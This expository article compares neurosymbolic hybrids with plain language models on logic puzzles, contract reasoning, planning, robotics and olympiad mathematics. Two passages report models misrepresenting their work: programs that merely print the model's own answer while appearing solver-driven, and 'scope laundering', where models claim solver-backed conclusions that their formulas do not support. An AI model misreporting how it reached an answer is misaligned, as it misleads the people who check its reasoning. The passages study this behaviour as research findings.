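Kimi-K2.5, a 2026 reasoning model from China, had almost no room to improve. The researchers found that nine of the 230 questions were faulty, so a perfect reasoner would have scored about 96%. They also report that the solver clearly beat voting among chains of thought for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but the general limit of 2,048 tokens per call may have cut those chains short.

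Hybrids can also do worse than the plain model when they aren't designed around the task. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-5, on ZebraLogic and three scheduling tasks. The models either answered directly or wrote a program, which they could revise up to five times if it crashed or found no solution. They saw the required format but no worked example of a translation.

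The four reasoning models did better by answering directly in 12 of 16 comparisons. The programs also became much less accurate as the problems grew, even though the solver was supposed to handle the larger search. Most of the errors that Amonkar and colleagues examined were mistranslated conditions, such as a meeting time copied incorrectly.

### Ordinary sentences are still hard to translate

FOLIO is a set of logic problems in more natural English than ProofWriter's. In *NL2Logic*, Putra, Basuki and colleagues (2026) built a translator that breaks each sentence into clauses and added it to Logic-LM. They tested 13 models with up to 27 billion parameters. About 99% of the resulting programs ran, but only 26% to 41% of the answers on FOLIO were right. Guessing among the three possible answers (true, false and uncertain) would get about a third right.

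With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the same system scored 91% on ProofWriter, which uses simple sentences, and 38% on FOLIO. The deduction was sound in both cases, so the difference must come mainly from the translation.

Part of the problem is that the system translates one sentence at a time, so it can fail to link related words such as "father" and "parent". A rival method that translated whole passages scored 61% on FOLIO with the largest model, compared with 40% for the new translator. Putra and colleagues did not report the same models' scores without a solver, so their results show that FOLIO is hard for small hybrids but do not show whether plain models do better.

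### Did the solver do the work?

Some hybrids score well with little help from their solver. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) told three reasoning models to translate problems and leave the solving to a program. They then read what the models wrote before translating, with the help of another language model as a judge. In 85% of 2,000 cases, the model had started solving the problem itself, and it usually reached a complete answer.

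Most of the programs then worked out the answer again independently, so the extra effort was only wasted. But about 9% of the programs that ran took at least part of the answer from the model's own reasoning, and 47 just printed it. These 47 looked like successful hybrids whenever the model's answer was right. When the model's answer was wrong, every program that just printed it was wrong too, while 32% of the independent programs still found a correct answer.

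Amonkar and colleagues replaced the names and numbers in each problem with placeholders, and the program received the actual values only when it ran. This removed 97% of the premature solving without making the programs less accurate. Asking the models not to solve the problem removed only about a quarter of it.

### What does a contract guarantee?

Hybrids ought to do well in law, where many questions consist of applying written rules to facts. For *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020), researchers translated parts of the US tax code and a set of invented cases into Prolog by hand. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023) reports that the translation covered nine sections and 376 cases, and that Prolog got every case right. A solver can therefore apply a statute perfectly if someone has already translated both the law and the facts.

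Real contracts are less tidy. *Know Your Limits* (June 2026) used ContractNLI, a collection of questions about 607 real confidentiality agreements. Each question asks whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or is neutral, meaning the passage doesn't settle it. The original labels reflected how people normally interpret contracts, so the researchers relabelled 400 examples under strict logic. Under the stricter standard, a statement follows only if the passage can't be true while the statement is false, and it contradicts the passage only if the two can't both be true.

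The new rules changed 109 labels, 89 of them to neutral. For example, one passage limits the use of information to the purpose for which it was disclosed. Most readers would probably conclude that nobody may use the information for purposes other than those stated in the agreement, but the agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure.

The team also added reworded statements that removed the need for such assumptions, which brought the total to 610 examples. They then compared four methods:

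- In the *plain* method, the model read the labelling instructions and answered.
- In the *structured* method, the model followed the steps for translating the passage into logic but answered directly.
- With *own formulas*, the model translated the passage and statement into logic and then gave the answer itself.
- With *Z3*, the solver worked out the answer from the model's formulas.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Always answering "neutral" would have scored 48%.

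| Model | Plain | Structured | Own formulas | Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 53.2 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 62.2 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 58.8 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 61.5 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

Z3 beat the plain prompt only for Claude. For DeepSeek and GPT-OSS, the plain prompt beat both formal methods. Some of Z3's poor results came from counting programs that still failed after three rounds of repair as wrong answers. These made up 23.6% of DeepSeek's programs and 28.7% of Llama's, but none of Claude's. Excluding them raises DeepSeek's accuracy with Z3 only to about 59%, still well below its accuracy with the plain prompt.

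Small differences in this table mean little. The two people who labelled the examples agreed on only 81% of them before a logician settled the rest, and they mostly disagreed about whether a statement followed or was neutral. The order of Claude's two formal methods is also uncertain. Claude's score of 74.5% with Z3 implies mistakes on 25.5% of the examples, but a separate breakdown of those mistakes adds up to 12%. If the breakdown is right, Z3 was the best method for Claude.

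### Right answers from the wrong formulas

If the main table is right, Claude did better by reading its own formulas than Z3 did by solving them, even though the solver can't make a mistake in logic. This is probably because Claude still has access to the contract's wording. Suppose a contract requires the return of "all materials, including copies", but Claude's formula mentions only materials. Asked whether the recipient must return copies, Claude can use the original wording and correctly answer yes. Z3 has only the formula, so it returns "neutral".

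The model's answer is more accurate here, but the formulas don't support it, so it isn't faithful to the logic. A lawyer who checked the formulas to see why the answer was yes wouldn't find the reason there, because the formulas didn't produce the answer.

*Know Your Limits* calls one form of this "scope laundering": the model presents a definite conclusion as the result of formal reasoning, but running the formulas gives "neutral". This happened in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen when failed programs are excluded. The prompt partly encouraged this mistake by asking the models to answer by running the solver, and they answered without running it. The opposite mistake, in which the solver reached a definite conclusion that the model missed, was much rarer, at 0.7% to 4.4%.

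Scope laundering sometimes gives the right answer, as in the example about copies, and sometimes a wrong answer that looks well supported. Accuracy doesn't show whether a model reasoned from its formulas or ignored them.

The choice of labels also matters. Strict labels suit a solver, which should answer "neutral" whenever an assumption is missing, but many of those answers would have been wrong under the original labels. Strict logic is appropriate for determining what a contract's words guarantee, but less so for predicting how a court would interpret them.

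The researchers suggest using the solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle a neutral case, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. A person would still make the judgement, as with the British nationality program's qualified answers, but the lawyer would have only a few specific questions to answer.

### Equal size, equal cost or the best available?

In *REASON*, a paper about designing chips for hybrid systems, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026) claim that hybrids consistently beat language models of comparable size and that small hybrids can match much larger commercial models. Their evidence is a chart of selected systems and tests. The ZebraExtreme results support the first claim for puzzles that require a very large search, but the contract results contradict it, since four of the five models did worse with Z3 than with a plain prompt.

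The best way to measure what a solver adds is to test the same model with and without it, because nothing else has to change. But both versions need enough tokens and equally careful prompts, since these can affect scores a lot. Without a solver, the Qwen3 model scored either 70.9% or 90.0% depending on the setup, and a single worked example also made a large difference to GPT-4o's results.

A small hybrid may also be much more specialised than a plain model. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) describes a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained to work with the Z3 solver. When its training did not include ZebraLogic's style of clue, it solved 81.1% of puzzles like those it had trained on but only 10.3% of ZebraLogic's. The solver worked the same way on both, so the weakness came from the language model.

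A language model's size is a poor guide to how much computing time a system needs, since it leaves out the solver and the number of times the system calls the model. When Wan and colleagues timed LINC, the solver took about 35% of the running time, and about 65% when they used a smaller language model.

Someone choosing a system on a budget needs to compare accuracy at equal cost, and *Draft-and-Prune* comes close to this for GPT-4o on AR-LSAT. Voting over twenty chains of thought used about 40,000 tokens per question and got 38% right, while five translations with a solver used about 31,000 tokens and got 64% right. The paper gives no token counts for Kimi-K2.5, but a single chain of thought did as well as ten translations with the solver, so the solver probably raised the cost without improving accuracy.

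To show that language models need solvers, a hybrid would have to beat the best plain model available. NeuralExactCover scored 97.9% on ZebraLogic, compared with 91.7% for the best plain model on the public leaderboard in June 2026. But that model was o3-mini, from January 2025, so the result doesn't show that hybrids beat the best language models of 2026. On AR-LSAT, where the comparison includes a 2026 reasoning model, the two approaches tied.

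A fair comparison should also consider which mistakes do the most harm. In the contract test, using Z3 instead of a plain prompt more than halved the share of examples in which a model wrongly said a statement followed from a contract that didn't settle it. For GPT-OSS, few of whose programs failed, that share fell from 17.4% to 8.2%, but the share in which it missed a statement that did follow rose from 6.5% to 18.1%. A lawyer who mainly wants to avoid false assurances might accept that trade-off, even though the solver made GPT-OSS less accurate overall.

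## Do hybrids and planners beat neural models at planning?

In AI, planning means finding a sequence of actions that turns a given starting situation into a desired one. A short program can check any proposed plan by working through its steps, whereas even trained people disagreed about many of the contract questions. The evidence on planning is therefore unusually firm, although the results have changed a lot since 2022.

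### A delivery in two steps

Suppose a truck is in Paris with a package inside, and there is a route from Paris to London. These facts make up the initial state, and the goal is for the package to be in London. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
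|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from Paris to London | Truck in Paris, route to London | Truck in London | Truck in Paris |
| Unload in London | Truck in London, package in truck | Package in London | Package in truck |

The plan is to drive and then unload. Any fact that an action doesn't mention stays the same, so the package is still in the truck after the drive. This rule builds in the default that caused trouble in the puzzle about Fred and the gun.

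People usually write such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). It separates the domain (the kinds of objects and actions) from the particular task, so one description of trucks and driving can work for any number of deliveries.

A classical planner is a program that solves these tasks by search. It starts from the initial state, works out which states the possible actions lead to, and continues from those until it reaches the goal. Checking every state soon becomes impossible, since one truck and 20 packages spread over ten cities already allow about 7 × 10²¹ states. The planner therefore uses a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far each state is from the goal. Greedy best-first search always continues from the state with the lowest estimate.

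One of the best-known heuristics, FF, solves a simplified version of the task in which no fact becomes false. Suppose the truck also has to end up back in Paris. The real plan takes three steps, but in the simplified version the truck still counts as being in Paris after it leaves, so FF estimates two. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) describes a planner that combines FF with landmarks, which are facts that every plan must make true at some point, such as the truck being in London.

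A poor heuristic can make the search very slow, but any plan the planner finds will still be valid, because it applies only actions whose preconditions hold and stops only when the goal is true.

### "LLMs can't plan"

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tests language models on tasks of this kind. Its main domain is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time to build the required stacks. Given the rules in English and a solved example, GPT-4 produced valid plans for 34.3% of 600 problems, none with more than five blocks. PlanBench also includes disguised versions, in which misleading words or random strings replace the ordinary names. Renaming does not affect a planner, but GPT-4's score fell to 4.3% with misleading words.

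Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued from such results, in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, that language models retrieve approximate plans from their training data. They reasoned that a model spends about the same time on each word however hard the question is, so it can't be searching for an answer as a planner does. They also reasoned that renaming the blocks would not affect a system that used the rules.

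They attribute more optimistic reports to a confusion between knowing about planning and producing a plan that works. A model can give sensible advice about organising a wedding, but people don't follow the advice word for word, so they don't notice when two of its steps conflict.

They also argued that the models could not catch their own mistakes. In one experiment, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points matched. Asking it to criticise and revise its answers made the results worse, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones. Kambhampati and colleagues recommended a version of propose and check instead.

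The point about time per word is weaker for reasoning models, which can write more words when a problem is harder. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested an early reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview. It solved 97.8% of small Blocksworld problems with ordinary names, 52.8% with misleading names and 37.3% with random strings as names. It solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and ordinary names. When the goal was impossible, it recognised this 27% of the time and gave a complete but unworkable plan 54% of the time.

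The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 small problems, averaging about a quarter of a second each. On the ordinary versions, o1-preview took 40 seconds and cost roughly 42 cents per problem. It was no longer plausible that language models couldn't plan, but there was still little reason to use one if a planner was available.

### Gemini against the competition winners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they have since updated to cover Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs, and generated 45 new tasks in each. Some of the Blocksworld tasks have hundreds of blocks and need plans of more than 1,000 steps.

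Each language model received the PDDL files and two solved examples from other domains, and had one attempt at each task, without tools. The planners had 30 minutes per task. The validation program VAL checked the language models' plans only to mark them, so the models were purely neural in the sense used here. The table compares Gemini with Scorpion Maidu, which won the competition's track for finding any valid plan.

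| Domain | What the plan must do | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | Serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | Gather data with planetary rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
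| Sokoban | Push boxes into place | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| **All 360 tasks** | | **234** | **245** | **231** |

A lead of 11 tasks is narrow when each task was attempted only once. Two other planners, DecStar and LAMA, solved 227 and 204, and someone who knew in advance which of the three planners to use in each domain would have solved 253. But language models have improved remarkably. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205.

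The scores differ far more on individual domains than in total. In Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way corridor towards a gate with loose nuts, and each spanner can tighten only one nut. A heuristic like FF doesn't capture this difficulty, because it simplifies the problem so that a used spanner is still usable. But picking up every spanner on the way always works, and Gemini solved all 45 tasks.

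Miconic also has a simple solution method, yet Gemini failed on nine tasks that all three planners solved. Length is probably part of the reason, since some of these tasks have hundreds of passengers and plans of over 1,400 steps, and a single error makes a plan invalid. But long plans don't always cause failure. GPT-5 completed one Miconic plan of 1,729 steps, far longer than the Tower of Hanoi solutions that the models failed to produce in Apple's tests. The planners' lead was larger in Rovers, where LAMA solved 34 tasks and Gemini solved 16.

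Most of the models solved far fewer tasks when the names were random. GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152 and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, but Gemini fell only from 245 to 231. That small drop is hard to explain if Gemini mainly retrieves plans by matching familiar words.

However, Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised the disguised domains, for example by identifying a grid with boxes to push as Sokoban. It did this consistently in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and never in the other four domains. Recognition doesn't seem to have helped its score much, because Gemini lost a net seven tasks in the four domains it recognised and another seven in the four it didn't. A better test of the retrieval explanation would use domains invented after the model's training, because all eight of these were already public.

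Smaller models have improved less evenly. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on separate parts of planning. Larger models that reasoned for longer were better at working out whether an action was possible and what it would change, but hardly any better at judging whether a situation could ever arise or which facts every plan must make true. Planners have heuristics for estimating both.

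The planners also need far less computing power. They run on a single processor core and typically finish within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the planners use orders of magnitude less energy.

A language model also doesn't guarantee that its plan works. Gemini gave no valid plan for 115 of the tasks, and without a checker a user might have acted on a faulty one. Checking each plan with VAL before using it would prevent this and make the system a hybrid. But VAL can't confirm that a plan is the shortest possible or that a task has no solution. A suitable planner can do both with enough time and memory, and planners still have a clear advantage when the plan must be optimal.

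### A robot that has to move the blocks

The hybrid won easily in a robot experiment at Tufts University. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of getting a simulated robot arm to solve the Tower of Hanoi, using numbered blocks and three platforms instead of disks and pegs.

One system was π0, a vision-language-action model: a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The other was a hybrid in which a trained network found the blocks in the camera images, a classical planner worked out the moves, and small trained controllers carried them out.

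Duggan and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete three-block games and half starting from random legal positions. The hybrid was trained on only 50 demonstrations, each of picking up a block and putting it down, and none of a whole game.

But unlike π0's data, the hybrid's data recorded the high-level states before and after each demonstration, with labels that people had assigned, and which transitions were feasible. A solver used this record to infer the actions' preconditions and effects in PDDL. Nobody entered the puzzle's rules directly, but a record of feasible transitions contains much of the same information. Counting demonstrations therefore understates how much information the hybrid was given.

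Duggan and colleagues trained two versions of π0. One received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi", while the other received the steps of an optimal plan, one at a time. The table shows the percentage of successful trials.

| Test | Hybrid | π0 alone | π0 with a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving one block | 99 | 87 | 59.6 |
| Three-block tower | 95 | 34 | 0 |
| Four-block tower | 78 | 0 | 0 |

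The version with a correct plan never finished a tower, so poor planning can't explain its failures. Duggan and colleagues attribute most of π0's failures to inaccurate movements. A three-block tower takes seven moves. If each move succeeds 87% of the time, independently of the others, all seven succeed about 38% of the time (0.87⁷). For the hybrid, which succeeds on 99% of moves, the same calculation gives 93% (0.99⁷). Both figures are close to the actual results, so the hybrid's more reliable handling of single blocks could account for nearly all of its lead with three blocks.

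With four blocks, π0 also failed to adapt. The smallest block should go to the middle platform first, but both versions seemed to repeat the three-block game, in which it goes to the right platform. Even with perfect planning, the version working alone would have finished only about 12% of four-block towers, which take 15 moves.

Duggan and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to plan the moves from pictures of the start and the goal. It gave an optimal plan in 84% of 50 attempts and an invalid one in the rest, while two much smaller models never gave a valid plan. The researchers did not connect GPT-5 to the hybrid's controllers, but multiplying 0.84 by the hybrid's 95% success rate suggests that a robot combining them would have solved about 80% of three-block towers, much closer to the hybrid's result than to π0's.

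The hybrid also used less energy. Fine-tuning π0 to work alone took 40 hours and 68.5 megajoules (about 19 kilowatt-hours), compared with 34 minutes and 0.85 megajoules for the hybrid. An attempt at the three-block tower used 7.96 kilojoules with π0 and 0.83 with the hybrid, about a tenth as much. Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* gives a lower figure of 5%. Dividing the energy per attempt by the success rate shows that π0 used about 27 times as much energy per completed tower. The four-block figures are less useful because the experimenters stopped any attempt that made no progress for 750 time steps, so π0's early failures used little energy.

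This is a single puzzle with fixed rules, which suits a planner well. Three blocks have only 27 legal arrangements and four have 81, so a planner with a correct description of the puzzle finds the answer almost at once. A robot clearing a kitchen table would not have such a tidy description of states and transitions, and someone would have to supply one.

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus treats the study as support for hybrids and as a vindication of Apple's Tower of Hanoi paper, though he concedes that this hybrid was purpose-built. The link to Apple's paper is doubtful because the models Apple tested made mistakes in writing out the moves, while π0 mostly failed at physically carrying them out.

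The Tufts result is compatible with Gemini's success for the same reason. Gemini received a complete description of the rules and only had to produce text. π0, a much smaller model, had to interpret camera images and control an arm, and the version working alone also had to infer the rules from examples. Duggan and colleagues show that a planner with good controllers beats one fine-tuned robot model at a structured task, but not that a planner beats the best language models at choosing the moves. Their trial of GPT-5 suggests that the difference would be modest on a puzzle this small.

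### Language models that write heuristics

A language model can also help a planner without producing plans itself. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, asked language models to write a heuristic for each domain as a short Python program. They generated 25 candidates per domain, tried each on training tasks and kept the best. A bad heuristic could waste the planner's time but could not make its plans invalid.

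A slow planner meant for teaching solved 373 of 720 competition tasks with heuristics written by DeepSeek-R1 and 243 with the FF heuristic. Fast Downward, a much faster planner, solved 324 with the best of six standard heuristics. Those six work in any domain and used no training tasks, so it is fairer to compare DeepSeek-R1's heuristics with a statistical method that also learned from training tasks. That method solved 371.

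Corrêa and colleagues later tested several models, including DeepSeek-R1, as planners. The tasks were new, but came from the same eight domains and the same range of sizes. DeepSeek-R1 solved 44% of them by writing plans itself, while the planner using DeepSeek-R1's heuristics solved 52%. The planner solved every task in Miconic, compared with 60% for the model alone, but only 24% in Childsnack, where the model alone solved 73%.

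In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) looked for a heuristic that would work in any domain. They had language models repeatedly rewrite a program, building on the best versions. The best resulting heuristic solved 368 of 720 tasks, compared with 352 for the best of 19 heuristics designed by people. It was a variant of the FF heuristic, which the models had apparently memorised, with extra penalties for steps that interfere with one another.

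These heuristics may overestimate the distance to the goal, so they are unsuitable for finding the shortest plan. A* search is the usual method for that. It always continues from the state with the lowest sum of the distance so far and the estimated distance remaining. The first plan it finds is optimal if the heuristic never overestimates. Testing a heuristic on examples can't prove that it never overestimates, because this has to hold for every state of every task.

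Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol write each heuristic together with a proof, which the proof-checking language Lean then verified. The heuristic for Miconic is simple enough to work out by hand:

estimate = 2 × passengers waiting + passengers aboard + floors still to visit

Each waiting passenger must get on and off, and each passenger aboard must get off. Suppose two people are waiting on floor 3 to go to floor 5, and a third is already in the lift, also going there. The estimate is 2 × 2 + 1 + 2 = 7. The shortest plan also takes seven actions: go to floor 3, let two people on, go to floor 5 and let three people off.

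The proof shows that the estimate is zero once everyone has arrived and that no single action can lower it by more than one. So an estimate of seven means at least seven actions remain, however many floors and passengers there are.

LeanPlan solved 281 of 900 competition tasks, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading planner for finding optimal plans. Much of the gain came from the Spanner domain, where LeanPlan's heuristic detects when too few spanners are left. Without Spanner, LeanPlan solved 209 tasks and Scorpion 191, and Scorpion did better in four of the ten domains. But LeanPlan also solved more tasks, 67 to 51, in three domains that were not public before the experiment, so the language model can't have memorised heuristics for them. Writing a heuristic and its proof took about 70 minutes and $17 per domain.

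No language model runs when these planners solve a new task, so they are symbolic programs at that point and not hybrids.

LeanPlan also addresses part of McCarthy's complaint that programs don't recognise their own limits. Each heuristic comes with a list of the assumptions behind its proof, and the planner checks them before it starts. It rejected three of the 1,170 test tasks because they failed these checks. The same checks exposed an error in the competition's training tasks, where one robot could move onto a tile that another already occupied.

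The checks and the proof apply only to the PDDL description, which somebody still has to get right. For example, the two-step delivery plan is provably the shortest for its description, but the description omits the English Channel.

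## What do mathematics and abstract puzzles show?

A program can check a mathematical proof as strictly as it can check a plan, but finding the proof often takes an idea that the problem doesn't mention. Olympiad geometry is a good test of whether such ideas have to come from a neural network, because several systems have tried the same 30 problems with different sources of ideas.

### Adding a point

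Take a triangle ABC in which AB and AC are equally long. The task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. A common classroom proof adds the midpoint of BC. AlphaGeometry, a hybrid that Google DeepMind published in 2024, would handle a problem like this as follows:

1. A symbolic engine applies its rules of geometry to the known facts until nothing new follows. Suppose it hasn't reached the goal.
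2. A language model proposes a new point, such as D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine starts again with the extra fact that BD = CD. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent, and the angles at B and C are equal.
4. If the goal were still out of reach, the language model would propose another point.

The engine does forward chaining. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that purely symbolic deduction of this kind can't introduce new objects, so the engine can't add D by itself. A poor suggestion wastes time but can't make the proof wrong.

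The language model learned without human proofs. The developers generated random figures, used the engine to derive whatever it could about them, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. Some proofs needed a point that was not needed to state the problem, and the model learned from these which points are worth adding. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports 100 million training examples.

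Trieu Trinh and colleagues tested their system, AlphaGeometry, on 30 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads. Its symbolic engine alone solved 14, and the full system solved 25. The average gold medallist would have solved about 26.

### Geometry without a neural network

In the 1970s the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-Tsun devised a method that turns geometry into algebra, so nobody has to think of a new point to add to the figure. For example, to prove that the midpoint of a right-angled triangle's longest side is equally far from all three corners, we can put the corners at (0, 0), (*a*, 0) and (0, *b*). The midpoint is then (*a*/2, *b*/2), and its squared distance from each corner is *a*²/4 + *b*²/4. Wu's method does this kind of algebra mechanically for figures with far more complicated equations. Its proofs are long calculations that usually give a reader little sense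 of why the theorem is true.

In 2024, Shiven Sinha and colleagues tried Wu's method on the 30 problems. It solved 15 alone and 21 when combined with older symbolic techniques, on a laptop with five minutes per problem. It also solved two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry had missed, so the two systems together solved 27.

The other symbolic approach keeps a deduction engine like AlphaGeometry's and chooses the new points by hand-written rules. AlphaGeometry's developers had tried this and solved 18 problems. According to *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), the developers' rules were too rigid. For example, one rule added the midpoint of AD if the figure contained the midpoints of AB and CD.

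That paper's own system, HAGeo, considers adding midpoints, reflections, intersections and the feet of perpendiculars. It uses the figure's coordinates to check which of these points happen to lie on some other line or circle, and prefers those. The midpoint of AB always lies on the line AB, so HAGeo ignores that, but the point may be useful if it also lies on a circle through three other points. HAGeo adds some random points as well. It solved 28 of the 30 problems on ordinary processors.

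| System | Source of new points | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | none | 14 |
| The same engine with fixed rules | hand-written rules | 18 |
| Wu's method with older techniques | none | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | language model | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry with Wu's method | language model | 27 |
| HAGeo | hand-written rules and chance | 28 |

The language model was important to AlphaGeometry, raising its score from 14 to 25. But HAGeo's result shows that people can describe promising points well enough in a few rules, so a neural network is not the only way to find them.

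HAGeo's lead over AlphaGeometry is less informative. HAGeo's designers worked almost two years later and could study the 30 problems, and symbolic engines had become much faster by then. AlphaGeometry2's engine, for example, runs about a hundred times as fast as the original's. Speed matters a great deal because a faster engine can try more points in the same time. When Wan and colleagues timed the original AlphaGeometry, the symbolic part took 63.8% of the running time.

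Hand-written rules may also do worse on problems that require adding many points to the figure. *GenesisGeo* (2025) warns that purely symbolic search becomes inefficient as the number of possible additions grows. A figure with ten points has 45 possible midpoints, one for each pair of points. Adding three midpoints one after another gives 45 × 55 × 66, or about 163,000 possibilities, and a midpoint is only one kind of construction.

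All of these systems are also narrow because a problem has to fit their formal language. The first AlphaGeometry's language could express only 66% of the olympiad geometry problems set from 2000 to 2024, and the system solved 54% of the full set. AlphaGeometry2 added statements about moving points and about sums of angles or lengths, which raised the coverage to 88%, and it solved 84%. It therefore solved about 95% of the problems its language could express, and most of its remaining failures were problems the language could not express. Symbolic systems have long had this difficulty, but it is manageable in a subject as stable as geometry.

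### Proofs in Lean and proofs in prose

For other parts of the olympiad, Google DeepMind built AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) had already described a neural network that wrote Lean proofs and solved two problems adapted from the international olympiad.

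At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, people had first translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each solved five of the six problems and reached gold-medal level with 35 points. They read the questions in English and wrote their proofs in ordinary prose within the contestants' time limit, and people marked the proofs. According to the companies, neither model used a proof checker, so their results count as purely neural.

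In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores on that year's olympiad, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. According to NDTV, seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores. A score alone doesn't show whether a system used Lean, so these results are evidence of AI's progress but not of which method is better.

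Systems that work in Lean have improved too. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, which takes a problem in English, translates it into Lean and develops the proof there. Lean can therefore reject a bad step during the search, before the system builds on it. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the system solved eight of the 12 problems in the Putnam, a hard university competition, by the time the contest ended, and the other four over the following days. One proof took 110 minutes and was 652 lines long.

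AI systems therefore do not need Lean to get excellent results at the olympiad. But somebody has to read proofs written in prose, which is easy enough for six problems and much harder for a long research paper. In 2026, AI systems began to produce such papers in large numbers.

### Finding a proof and certifying it

Lean can help to find a proof, as it does in AxiomProver, or certify an existing one. The best-documented discovery of autumn 2026 is a clear case of certification. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that smooth solutions to the standard equations of fluid motion can break down at a singularity in finite time. According to the company's timeline, quoted by Willison (2026), a team of AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, sending 2.7 million messages. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent another 17 hours putting the proof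 into Lean and checking it.

The timeline doesn't support crediting Lean with the discovery, but it also doesn't show that the discovery was purely neural, since the agents may have run other programs as they worked.

In October OpenAI released a large collection of further results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that many of the proofs came with Lean versions and that the company would add others as it obtained them. An average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, marks which results had Lean proofs. For the rest, which Lean had not yet checked, it quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

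On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. According to his account, as summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started with an easier setting and steered the work towards another in which two ideas could be combined, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Lean certified the result, but this account doesn't mention Lean helping to find it.

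OpenAI's December result adds a complication because the checked proof is not the one in the lead paper. An internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any smooth four-dimensional space with the overall shape of a sphere is smoothly equivalent to the standard sphere. A counterexample, called an exotic sphere, can be matched point for point with the standard sphere so that the matching is continuous in both directions, but never smooth in both.

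GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function *y* = *x*³, which matches the number line with itself. Both the function and its inverse are continuous, but the inverse, the cube root, has no finite slope at zero, so the match isn't smooth in both directions. This doesn't make the line exotic, because *y* = *x* is a match that is smooth in both directions. To show that a sphere is exotic, a proof has to rule out every smooth match.

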